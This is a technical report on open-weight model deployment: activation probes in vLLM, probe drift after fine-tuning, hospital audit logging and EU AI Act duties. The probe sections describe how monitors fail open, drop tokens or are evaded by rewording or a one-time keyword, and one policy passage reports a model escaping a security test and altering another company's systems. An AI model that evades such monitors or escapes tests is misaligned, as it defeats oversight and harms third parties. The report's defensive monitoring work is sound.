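Training a probe takes little compute. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) ran 2,000 online comments that people had rated toxic or harmless through the small model GPT-2 and fitted a probe to the activations at the last token of each comment. This took about four minutes on a laptop. The probe classified 74% to 78% of new comments correctly, depending on the layer, which is accurate enough to demonstrate the method but not for a real filter.

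An operator who holds a model's weights can read every number the model computes, provided the inference server supports this. The provider of a closed model can run probes, but its customers cannot. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) points out that commercial interfaces do not give customers the activations.

### Matching activations to requests

vLLM handles its users' requests in groups. In each *forward pass*, one run through all the model's layers, it stacks tokens from different requests into a single table of numbers with one row per token. The rows carry no names. A probe that read the wrong row could stop one student's answer because of what another student had asked.

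Khatri's company, Wrynx, published Undercurrent in November 2026 as an open-source library for running probes on live requests. At every step, Undercurrent reads vLLM's schedule, which lists the requests in order, the number of tokens vLLM has already processed for each, and the number it is processing now. A token's position in its own request is the number of tokens already processed plus its place in the current group. If that position is at or beyond the length of the prompt, the token belongs to the answer. Here is a made-up step with nine rows, counting from zero:

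| Rows | Request | Already processed | Positions | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | A: 5-token prompt, just arrived | 0 | 0–4 | Prompt |
| 5 | B: 8-token prompt, being answered | 10 | 10 | Third token of the answer |
| 6–8 | C: 12-token prompt, split over several steps | 4 | 4–6 | Prompt |

In the next step, B might finish while A starts its answer with a single row. C's next three tokens would then take rows 1 to 3. Row 3 would have belonged to A in one step and to C in the next, so Undercurrent has to match rows to requests again at every step. If it finds an unknown request, it reports an error instead of guessing.

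Even with the right row, a programmer can easily read the wrong numbers. To save time, vLLM's version of Llama waits until the next layer starts before adding each layer's result to the residual stream. Until then, it stores the latest result and the earlier total separately. If the total is 7.0 and the latest result is 0.4, the residual stream should be 7.4, but an obvious implementation would return 0.4. The probe would still produce a score, with no sign that it was meaningless. Undercurrent avoids this error by adding the two values itself.

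Khatri tested this by loading the same tiny models in vLLM and in Hugging Face's Transformers, a slower and simpler program for running models. The activations agreed to within one part in a thousand, as the test required. The mistake described above would have produced an error about as large as the activations themselves.

Undercurrent relies on parts of vLLM that its developers have not documented and may change, so it accepts only the 0.28 series of vLLM. If the next vLLM release fixes a security flaw, the university may have to choose between installing the fix and keeping its probe until Undercurrent supports that release.

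### Stopping an answer

An Undercurrent probe can run in two ways. An *inline* probe runs while the model waits and can stop the answer. An *asynchronous* probe gets copies of the activations through a queue and reports what it finds while the model carries on writing. The operator chooses how each probe behaves when it is too slow:

| Setting | If the probe is too slow |
|---|---|
| Inline, no time limit (the default) | The model waits until the probe finishes |
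| Inline with a time limit, then continue | Fails open: the answer goes on unchecked |
| Inline with a time limit, then abort | Fails closed: the answer stops |
| Asynchronous, dropping data | The answer goes on, and the probe misses some tokens |
| Asynchronous, blocking | The model slows to the probe's pace |

The university might use an inline probe to detect working exploit code and an asynchronous one to detect signs of distress in long conversations. When a user shows signs of distress, a member of staff should follow up, and cutting off the answer could do harm.

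Undercurrent also has a *circuit breaker* for inline probes with a time limit. After five consecutive timeouts or errors, it switches the probe to the default mode, logs a warning and sends an alert. The default mode has no time limit, so an operator who set one to keep the service responsive would lose it when the probe became slow. Suppose the limit is 250 milliseconds and a probe that fails closed starts to take ten seconds. The first five requests would each stop after 250 milliseconds, and later ones would wait the full ten seconds. The university should test the server with a deliberately slow probe before opening the service.

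On vLLM, a wait with a time limit delays every request in the batch, including students' requests that the probe is not checking. Undercurrent's documentation therefore recommends the default mode or asynchronous probes for servers with several simultaneous users. In the default mode, the probe has to be fast.

After an answer is aborted, the model still writes at least one more token, and a few more if the server is busy, because vLLM plans a whole step before it checks for aborted requests. If vLLM's engine runs in a separate process, Undercurrent collects the activations only after each step, which can add another step of delay. One or two extra tokens of an exploit are harmless, but they might not be for other material, such as a password. A proxy that holds back each piece of text until a guard has checked it would also hold back these tokens.

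### What a probe costs in speed

Khatri gives a formula for the time that inline probes add to each step:

added time ≈ Σ mₑ(t_c + t_p,ₑ)

For each probe *e*, mₑ is the number of activation lists it reads in that step, t_c is the time to copy one list out of the model, and t_p,ₑ is the time the probe takes to score it. Suppose copying takes 0.05 milliseconds and scoring takes 0.16, and the probe reads three layers for every token of the answer. The probe then adds 3 × 0.21 = 0.63 milliseconds per token. A model that writes 50 tokens a second normally takes 20 milliseconds per token, so the probe makes the answer take about 3% longer.

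That figure is for one student. If the server answers 32 students in the same step and processes their activations one at a time, as the inline design implies, the probe adds about 20 milliseconds and halves the speed for everyone. Reading only the last token of each prompt, at one layer, would add far less time because the probe would run once per request.

Wrynx measured the speed of its own product, and only on GPT-2 running on a laptop's main processor with Hugging Face's software. Throughput with probes stayed within 7% of throughput without them, but runs without probes varied by about 5% among themselves, so the direct timing is more informative. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the usual 47 milliseconds. A token might take 10 milliseconds on a graphics processor, where the same 1.28 milliseconds would be 13%. Khatri makes no claim about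 speed on graphics processors, and no one has published speed figures for Undercurrent on vLLM.

The formula also leaves out a slowdown that occurs even when no probes run. vLLM normally records the model's operations as *CUDA graphs*, which the graphics processor can replay without waiting for instructions. Undercurrent's code does not run during a replay, so the operator has to turn the graphs off, and the model runs more slowly without them.

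In another test, Khatri gave an asynchronous probe 100 milliseconds of work per token, about twice the time the model needed to generate one. When Undercurrent dropped data the probe couldn't keep up with, the model kept its speed, but the probe received only about half of the tokens. When Undercurrent made the model wait instead, the probe received every token, but throughput fell by 53%. If data is dropped, an overloaded asynchronous probe therefore lets tokens through unchecked, and the operator will notice only by checking the count of dropped items.

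### Other ways to get activations out of vLLM

At least three other tools read activations in vLLM, and their developers had different purposes in mind:

| Tool | What it captures | What it can do during an answer | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercurrent | Residual stream and the outputs of parts of each layer | Stop it | No figure for vLLM |
| IBM's vLLM Hook | Hidden states, and the queries and keys behind the model's attention | Change the activations to steer it | 1% for one check, in an earlier version |
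| vLLM's own extraction | Hidden states of chosen layers, saved to files | Nothing | 20% to 42% lower throughput on prompts |
| vllm-lens | Residual stream | Change the activations to steer it | About 20% slower |

"Hidden states" here means each layer's output. The costs are not comparable, because each comes from a different model and task.

IBM's comparison is the closest to the university's choice between a guard model and an internal check. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, timed a detector for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text are meant to take over the model. The detector measures the model's attention to its original instructions, and a low value suggests an attack. A request took 1.060 seconds without the check, 1.072 with it, and 1.153 when a second call to the same model did the checking. The internal check added about 1% to the request time and the second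 call about 9%. These times come from IBM's own demonstration on one 8-billion-parameter model.

IBM has since rebuilt the tool. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that it now keeps CUDA graphs and works with the ordinary `vllm serve` command. Undercurrent instead requires an operator to build the probe into a separate server program. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown as small but give no number. vLLM Hook analyses the activations after capturing them, so an operator who wants to block an answer has to hold it back until the analysis is done.

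vLLM's built-in extraction serves a different purpose. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that its developers wanted training data for small "draft" models, which guess the main model's next tokens to speed it up. The extraction pretends to be such a draft model, receives the hidden states and writes them to disk. The first version saved only the prompt's hidden states. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, it can now include the answer, but the operator must turn off the splitting of long prompts over several steps.

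A file with the activations from four layers of an 8,000-token text takes up 268 megabytes. If the university saved four layers for each of its 20,000 daily requests, at 460 tokens for a request and its answer combined, it would fill about 300 gigabytes a day. Each file also contains the tokens, and so the full text of what the student wrote. It makes more sense to score the activations immediately and then delete them.

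The slowdown in the table was measured by a competitor, Project DMX. Its *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* found that vLLM's built-in extraction cut throughput on prompts by 20.4% with one request at a time and 41.7% with 32. Project DMX's own system captured more data and reduced throughput by 2.7% with 32 requests. FrootLab, the University of Maryland group behind it, calls it an early research system.

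vllm-lens is a research tool that Alan Cooney developed and published through a UK government account. Its developers' post, *vLLM-Lens*, reports that it was about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it captured one layer for every token. Its main strength is size. It ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a model of a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on four linked machines. A hosting company that serves models of that size could use it to test probes, though it returns the activations only after the answer is complete.

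llama.cpp and Ollama have less support for reading activations. llama.cpp's library lets a programmer add code that receives intermediate results while the model runs, but the programmer would have to write the probe and the code that matches results to requests and stops an answer. Wrynx plans a llama.cpp version of Undercurrent but has not released one. Ollama's chat interface returns text but not activations. Someone who wants a probe on a small machine can run the model with Hugging Face's Transformers, which Undercurrent supports most fully. Undercurrent handles one request at a time there, which is enough for one person, and an abort takes effect before the next token.

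### Probes compared with guard models

A probe can match a much larger guard model on the kind of text it learned from. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B with WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 labelled prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. They averaged the activations at one layer over each prompt, and then scored about 1,700 new prompts from the same collection:

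| Classifier | F1 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 86.9% | 5,377 |
| Polynomial probe | 88.5% | 1.4 million |
| GPT-4o mini, with a prompt | 86.6% | Not public |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.9% | 8 billion |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 69.9% | 2.6 billion |

The comparison favours the probes because only they were trained on this collection, as Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge. The linear probe's parameter count also excludes the 27-billion-parameter model that supplies its activations, although the operator is running that model anyway.

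Oldfield and colleagues designed the *polynomial probe*, which extends a linear probe with terms for combinations of activations. These terms let it detect pairs of activations that matter only together. The operator can choose to calculate them only for requests that are hard to classify with the linear part alone. Used this way, the probe did about as well as the full version, with little more computation than a linear probe needs.

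The linear probe did much worse on other collections. On ToxicChat, it caught 78.7% of the toxic messages and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others. Only a third of the messages it flagged were toxic. Its F1 was 46.3%, compared with the almost 80% OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-safeguard. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, the probe wrongly flagged 32.6% of the permitted texts.

Oldfield and colleagues mainly blame different standards. For example, ToxicChat's labellers allowed a request for a love story in which the girl dies, but the paper's more complex probes flagged it. To change a probe's standard, an operator has to label new examples and retrain the probe, not just rewrite the policy.

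The probe could still screen requests before gpt-oss-safeguard does, using little compute. At the ToxicChat rates, it would pass about 2,500 of the 20,000 daily requests to gpt-oss-safeguard and miss about a fifth of the harmful ones. The university could lower the probe's threshold to catch more harmful requests, but gpt-oss-safeguard would then have more requests to check.

### Writing rules for activations

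*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) is designed to make probes as easy to adjust as a written policy. It trains a detector for 23 small concepts, called *cognitive elements*, rather than for a broad category such as "fraud" or "hate speech". These elements include making a threat, asking someone to click a link, and discussing tax. An operator then combines them into rules. The phishing rule, for example, applies when the model is creating content and is also either telling someone to click or hand something over, or dealing with personal information.

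To train the detector for threats, they collect about 300 short threatening sentences, ask the model to revise each one while thinking about making threats, and record its activations as it writes. A small neural network learns to recognise all 23 concepts from recordings like these, and can find several in the same token. Changing a rule requires no new training as long as the new rule uses only concepts the network has already learned.

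Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral 7B. For each kind they had 100 harmful conversations for testing and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. The table shows averages over the nine:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96% | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 93% | 3% |
| One activation detector per kind of misuse | 92% | 7% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones let through. The third row supports the central idea because that method also reads activations but learns each kind of misuse as a whole.

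The results are less convincing than they look. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the nine sets of test conversations, so the detector may partly have learned how GPT-4.1 writes. On 500 conversations from UltraChat, a public set of general chatbot dialogues, GAVEL's false-alarm rate was 8.8%, far higher than on the harmless conversations in the main test. The phishing rule also matches an ordinary newsletter that asks readers to click a link.

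GAVEL did better on disguised conversations. When Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted harmful conversations with innocent chatter, GPT-4 as a judge caught only 12% of those that encouraged delusions and 15% of those about election interference, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. It also worked in Spanish and Mandarin with concepts trained in English, catching 86% to 98% of four kinds of misuse. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds per token, under 1% of the 31.8 milliseconds a token took.

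GAVEL allows "not" in its rules, so the university could write one that blocks exploit code unless the conversation concerns the security course's practice machines. But in the published tests, a concept usually counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. A student could therefore get around the rule by mentioning a practice machine once before asking for the router exploit. The university would need to limit the exception to recent text or, better, tie it to the student's login.

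### Probes after fine-tuning or quantisation

A guard model reads text, so it works with any main model, but a probe works with only one set of weights, and operators often change the weights. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in up to twelve ways and scored the new activations with the old probes. With six layers and five repetitions, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

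Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A guess gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. He counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a final value below 0.70 as a failure:

| Change to the model | Comparisons | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
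| The same adapters merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning an already quantised model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning often affected the probes, but rounding the weights hardly did. Merging the adapter made no difference, so the cause is the training, not how the operator serves the model. Across all changes, 57% of the comparisons for private information showed a large drop, compared with 8% for requests the model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to handle private information differently, which may explain part of that gap.

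AUC can understate the damage for an operator who needs few false alarms. The median AUC of the harmful-request probes fell by only 0.024 across all changes. But when Duan set the false-alarm rate at 1%, the share of harmful requests that the median probe caught fell by ten percentage points.

The information usually remains in the activations, but in a different direction from the one the probe reads. When Duan trained new probes on the changed models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair keeps the old probe and requires no labeled data. The operator runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models, calculates a transformation from the new activations to the old ones, and applies it before the probe. In a test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it. Duan's standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half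 of its lost performance or its score rose above 0.70, but the private-information probes returned to about their original level.

Only two models took part, and none of the quantisation methods was a GGUF format such as the Q4_K_M that many llama.cpp and Ollama users run. An operator could act on the results like this:

| Change | What to do with the probe |
|---|---|
| New version of vLLM | Compare activations from a few prompts with saved ones |
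| Quantisation | Test the probe on a small labelled set and reset the threshold |
| Fine-tuning, or installing someone else's fine-tuned copy | Don't rely on the probe until it passes a full test; try the label-free repair, then retrain |
| Different base model | Train a new probe |

The small firm that retrains a model on its customer correspondence would need the third row. Retraining could weaken the model's refusals and its probe at the same time, and the probe would keep producing scores with no sign that it had weakened.

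Developers could save operators some of this work by publishing trained probes with their model weights, since a linear probe is only a few thousand numbers. But the student who wants the router exploit could download both and reword the request at home until the score fell below the threshold. Khatri warns that nobody knows how well probes withstand deliberate attacks and that a probe should never be the only safeguard. The university would do better to train its own probe, keep it private and leave the guard model in place behind it.

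## Keeping records when a hospital runs its own model

A guard model or a probe has to decide on a request within seconds. People can check only later whether it decided well, or whether a doctor relied on a wrong answer, and they need a record to do so. When a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, only the hospital can keep that record.

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs its own model. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that staff open inside Epic, the hospital's patient record software. The assistant uses Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which runs on vLLM on a $400,000 server that the hospital also uses for research and other projects. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital that only wants to run a smaller model could manage with less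 than $50,000 of hardware.

A doctor's question takes this route:

1. The doctor opens the assistant from a patient's file, and Epic issues a token that limits it to data the doctor may already see.
2. The assistant gathers the patient's age, allergies, conditions and medication, and adds up to 20 notes and reports, within a budget of 50,000 characters. It can also fetch the ten most recent documents from a regional network.
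3. LiteLLM, a proxy, applies usage limits and passes everything to vLLM.
4. The model writes an answer, and the interface lists the documents behind it.

After a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, Saint-Luc opened the assistant to the whole hospital. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages in 14,910 conversations. Users mostly asked for a specific fact or a summary, and in 11% of the conversations they asked for help with a clinical decision.

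The hospital's Epic system logs access to patient data, a versioning system links answers to model builds, and a project team reviews staff feedback. Griot and colleagues write that no data persists outside the application's session. But the interface lists a doctor's earlier conversations, and the team classified the pilot's conversations from their opening messages, so some text must remain after the session ends. Griot and colleagues do not give a retention period or list the fields in the log, so the record proposed below is a design for a hospital like Saint-Luc rather than a description of its practice.

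### Default logs in vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama

Inference servers can produce three kinds of record. *Performance counters* are running totals and current values, such as the number of requests so far. A *request log* has an entry for each request, with or without its text. A *trace* records the path of one request through several programs and how long each step took.

| | vLLM | llama.cpp's server | Ollama |
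|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | On | Off | Timings and token counts come with each answer |
| Text of requests | Off | Off; one option saves prompts to a folder | Not in the ordinary log, which has the time, address, status and duration |
| Text of answers | Off | No separate option | Not in the ordinary log |

Red Hat's *Viewing AI Inference Server metrics* shows that an ordinary `vllm serve` command makes the counters available. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists request logging as off by default. It also lists an outdated option for turning logging off, which suggests that older versions had it on, so a hospital with an old installation should check whether requests are being logged. To log answers as well, the operator needs a second option, which works only when request logging is on. According to Red Hat, vLLM sets no limit on the length of a logged prompt. At Saint-Luc,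 a single entry could contain 50,000 characters of a patient's history.

llama.cpp's developers intend their prompt-saving option only for debugging, according to Debian's manual. The server also has a monitoring page, on by default, that shows the requests in progress but keeps no history.

These defaults protect patients in a careless hospital, because their records are not kept in a system log that every technician can open. They also leave that hospital without evidence when something goes wrong, because turning on logging afterward does not recover earlier activity.

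Traces can also contain text. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo, its software for coordinating several inference servers, can attach the full content of each request to its trace and send the result to several destinations at once. An engineer who turns this on to find a slow component may copy patient text into a monitoring system that far more people can read.

### Errors that the counters miss

vLLM's documentation describes two groups of counters: one for the state of the server, and one for the size and timing of requests. Neither covers whether an answer is right. A sample in NVIDIA's *vLLM Observability* counts 15 successful requests that ended because the answer had reached its maximum length. If a list of a patient's drugs broke off after the sixth, vLLM would count that as a success.

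Doctors in the Saint-Luc pilot reported problems that illustrate the gap:

| Problem | Trace in the counters |
|---|---|
| A summary mentioned that the team was considering palliative care, which was not in the file | None |
| A summary left out pathology results | None |
| The assistant misread part of a score for bleeding risk | None |
| No answer came after three minutes | A slow or failed request |

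In the palliative care case, the doctor confirmed that the team was considering palliative care but had not yet written it down. The model had probably guessed, which a reader could not have known from the summary.

Misuse is just as hard to spot. If a nurse with legitimate access asks for a summary of a neighbour's psychiatric history, the request has a normal length, takes a normal time and ends without an error.

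A second hospital, University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany, has had a similar experience running Llama 3.2 Vision 90B on its own server. Meta's licence doesn't allow European companies to use such multimodal models, though a public hospital may not count as a company. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues surveyed the model's users in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (2026). Of the 91 who answered fully, 70% were extremely or moderately satisfied with speed and reliability. But 34 criticised the quality of the answers, and 12 of those mentioned false information, such as invented references.

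Asking users to report errors has limited value because they rate few answers. In the Saint-Luc pilot, doctors rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. After the hospital-wide launch they rated 190, under 1% of the total. Answers with good ratings can also contain errors. One doctor gave a thumbs-up but noted in the comment that the assistant had failed to transcribe a surgical plan.

Suppose 1% of about 20,000 answers contained a serious error. If staff rated one answer in a hundred regardless of quality, they would rate about two of the 200 bad answers. They probably rate bad answers more often than good ones, but they can't report an error they don't notice.

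Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. The sample is the better starting point, because the second model can make the same mistakes as the first. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no serious error, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the model's answers contain one. At five minutes per answer, the review takes 25 hours, which a hospital can manage every few months.

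### Difficulties that NIST collected

Other organisations have run into the same problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers. Its report NIST AI 800-4, which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) published as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, is a catalogue of difficulties rather than a set of instructions. It divides monitoring into six categories, which a hospital could turn into questions:

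| Category | Possible question for the hospital | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Did the last update make summaries worse? | The same test cases before and after |
| Operation | Do answers come quickly enough during morning rounds? | Performance counters |
| Human factors | Do doctors open the sources before they copy an answer? | Clicks and edits |
| Security | Is somebody trying to get round the guard model? | Request records and guard verdicts |
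| Compliance | Which version wrote this answer? | Version and hash in the record |
| Large-scale impacts | Do patients with foreign-language files get worse summaries? | A review across many patients |

The first category is difficult because monitoring requires comparing the model's output with correct answers. Rao and colleagues report that these are often late, expensive or missing. If a summary omits an early sign of cancer, the hospital may not find out until a year later.

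Scattered logs are another obstacle. At Saint-Luc, each question passes through Epic, the chat interface, the document search, LiteLLM and vLLM. To reconstruct what happened, somebody has to match five sets of log entries by time, which fails when two doctors ask questions at the same moment. The hospital can fix this by giving each question a random number at the start and having every program log it.

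Of Saint-Luc's 190 ratings, 90 were positive, although one workshop participant expected automated requests for feedback to attract only unhappy users. The written comments were closer to this prediction, since 13 of the 18 in the pilot came with a negative rating.

When a hospital runs its own copy of the weights, the model stays the same until somebody replaces the file, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. The answers can still get worse, because the inference server, the document search and the patients all change. The hospital should repeat its tests after every update. NIST (2026) lists how often to test between updates as an open question.

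Participants also asked who should monitor the model and who should fix any problems found. With open weights, the hospital has to do both. One participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Even a developer who wanted to help would seldom learn of a fault, because logs may contain personal data that the hospital cannot lawfully share without consent. Staff could instead reproduce the error with an invented patient and send that example to the developer, Alibaba.

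The hospital has no record when a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot on a personal phone. Rao and colleagues list this kind of use as a gap in workplace monitoring. An in-house assistant that works well is probably the best protection against it.

### One record for each answer

The following record would let a reviewer investigate most complaints. The entries are invented:

| Field | Example |
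|---|---|
| Question number and time | 7f3a91, 14 September 2026, 09:42:10 |
| User and role | Staff code 2217, emergency doctor |
| Patient | Code K83-5520 |
| Model | Qwen3-235B at eight bits, with the hash of its files |
| Software and settings | Versions of vLLM, the chat template and the system prompt; temperature |
| Documents supplied | Identifiers and versions of 14 notes and reports |
| Question | "Summarise the last admission" |
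| Answer | Full text, and whether it ended normally |
| Guard verdict | Allowed under version 3 of the policy |
| Human action | Doctor corrected one dose and saved the summary |

To identify the model, the hospital should calculate a hash of the model file each time it loads the model and copy the hash into every record. llama.cpp's server can report a nickname that the operator chose, the path of the model file and the software's build number, but all three could stay the same if a technician put a different file at that path. At eight bits per weight, Qwen3-235B takes up about 235 gigabytes, so hashing it takes minutes at each start and adds no time to each request.

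Reviewers also need the model's answer, because they may not be able to reproduce it. llama.cpp's developers warn that reusing cached computation from an earlier prompt can change the result, even with the same settings. Their server also reports whether a request exceeded the model's context window. That report belongs in the record, because a doctor should know if a summary covers only part of a file.

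The list of documents the model received helps to locate a fault. One omission in the pilot occurred because the hospital's system had not indexed the pathology results correctly. A reviewer who checked the list would see that no pathology report had reached the model and would repair the index. Without the list, the hospital might waste weeks testing other models.

Human action is the most valuable field and the hardest to fill. If a doctor reads an answer and changes a prescription, the chat program doesn't record the change. It can record a click on a button that inserts the text into the patient's notes, and the record system can then store the difference between the inserted text and the version the doctor signed. Griot and colleagues also propose indirect signals, such as the time until the next question. A doctor who immediately rephrases the question was probably not satisfied with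 the answer.

An administrator with full access to the server can alter a log. To make changes detectable, the logging program can include in each record a hash of the previous one, so that anyone who changes record 500 must also recalculate every later record. If the hospital sends the latest hash to an outside party each night, even a fully recalculated log will not match the hash that party holds. This protects an honest hospital against a dishonest employee, but it does not prevent a management that wants no evidence from keeping no log.

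### Patient text in the log

Even if each of Saint-Luc's 20,225 messages had come with the full 50,000 characters of context, the text would fill only about one gigabyte. Storing it would put patients' privacy at risk, though, because each record would hold a condensed medical history outside the system that the hospital built to protect such histories. The hospital can avoid most of this risk by storing identifiers for the documents instead of their text. Epic already has the originals, and a reviewer who needs them can open them under Epic's access rules.

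Questions and answers still contain patient details. Software can remove names and dates, but a rare disease and an unusual accident may identify someone just as well. European data protection law treats such data as personal if somebody can still link it to the patient.

If the hospital replaces each eight-digit patient number with a plain hash, a thief can hash all 100 million possible numbers on a laptop and match each code to its patient number. The hash should therefore include a secret key, which the hospital stores on another machine.

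Access could depend on the reader's task:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Technicians | Counters and error messages, no text |
| Clinical reviewers | Reported answers and the random sample, with text |
| Security staff | Users, times and guard verdicts; text only after a second person approves |
| Data protection officer | The log of who has read which records |
| Researchers | Totals, or text after a separate approval |

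The records also expose staff, and a young doctor may hesitate to ask a basic question if a head of department can read it later. The hospital should rule out using the log for appraisals and tell staff so. Otherwise, the people who most need help will go back to using AI tools on their phones.

A hospital could reasonably start by deleting the text after six months and keeping the remaining fields for two years. It would keep records that belong to an open complaint or investigation until that closes, and anything a doctor saves in the patient's notes follows the rules for those notes. Six months is too short for some delayed diagnoses, but keeping the text longer increases what a thief can take, and the remaining fields would still show which model and documents the doctor had used.

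### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires logs of a high-risk system to be kept for at least six months. The Act distinguishes the developer of a general-purpose model from the organisations that build the model into a system or use that system.

Developers who publish a model under an open-source licence get a partial exemption. Cooley explains that they need not provide certain technical documents or the information usually given to other developers who build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations.

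This exemption is unfortunate for a hospital because it removes the information on a model's abilities and limits that a builder of medical software needs most. Cooley adds that a business running its own model may have no provider to compensate it for harmful or inaccurate output. Saint-Luc tests each new model on medical exam questions and its own tasks, then has experienced doctors try it before other doctors get it.

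Whether a model qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption depends on its licence. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict use or limit the number of users, so Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence qualifies but Llama's does not. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then, including Qwen3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

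Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the Act. The Commission's guidelines draw the line at a third of the computing power that went into the original. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. Alibaba reports 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-235B:

6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

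A third of that is 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of the hospital's own text would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, some 120,000 times less. Almost no hospital will exceed this threshold. It measures computation rather than danger, so a few dozen training steps that remove a model's refusals also fall far below it.

The hospital can more easily become the provider of a *system*. Under the Act, an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is its provider, even if only its own staff use it. If Saint-Luc did this, it would have the duties of both provider and user.

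Those duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, and the assistant may not be one. Medical software counts as high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it. Saint-Luc puts its assistant in class IIa, for which a commercial manufacturer would need such an assessment. But it notified the Belgian authorities of the assistant as an *in-house device*, and the rules largely exempt devices that a hospital makes for its own use. A lawyer could therefore argue that the assistant is not high-risk. Saint-Luc chose not to rely on this argument and aligned the system with the high-risk requirements in advance.

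If the system is high-risk, the main duties on records and incidents are these:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically | Provider |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise | Provider and user |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk | User |
| Tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident | User |
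| Report a serious incident within 15 days at most, or 10 after a death | Provider |

For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The medical device rules cover injuries and, for in-house devices, require the hospital to review its clinical experience and correct faults. The Act does not require every log to contain the full text of questions, so a hospital can comply with fairly brief records. A separate duty to mark generated content applies regardless of risk class.

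Under the original Act, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The duties for medical devices have not yet started under either timetable. Saint-Luc was still right to start early, because it cannot add an audit trail to answers its doctors have already used.

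### Policy in the United States and China

The US government has no comparable duties for open weights. It runs a voluntary and largely secret review of advanced models before release. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that this review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and an association of small technology companies, which were resisting restrictions on Chinese models. His best example of why the gap matters is Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The closed version 1.1 had escaped from a security test and altered another company's systems, and it is hard to see why its successor should need less testing just because anyone can download it.

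A model's origin may come to matter more than its openness. According to Cooley, the US and other governments have begun to consider where foreign models come from and how their developers handle data. Cooley advises businesses to check both before adopting such a model. If this led to restrictions, an American hospital that had copied Saint-Luc's design might have to replace Qwen. It could do so faster if it had recorded which systems used the model and how well the model had done on the hospital's tests.

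Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech as support for both openness and control, with the balance still undecided. He expects Chinese officials to stop open-weight releases only if the security risks outweigh the economic and reputational gains and cannot be reduced in other ways. The standards body TC260, which publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, favours rules within the open-source community. According to Tse and colleagues, it wants developers and communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security.

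If Beijing stopped the releases, Saint-Luc's copy of Qwen would keep working, but the hospital could no longer count on a better version from the same developer. The test cases and reviewed answers in its records would help it choose a replacement.

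## Watermarks and fingerprints for tracing text and models

If Saint-Luc stopped using Qwen tomorrow, Alibaba would probably not notice. Tse and colleagues count this blindness among the misuse risks of open weights, because the developer cannot trace a misuse to its source. The developer has only indirect signals:

| Signal | What the developer can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Roughly how popular a file is | Who uses it and for what |
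| Modified versions on Hugging Face | Which changes people publish, such as removed refusals | Private versions, and those that name no parent |
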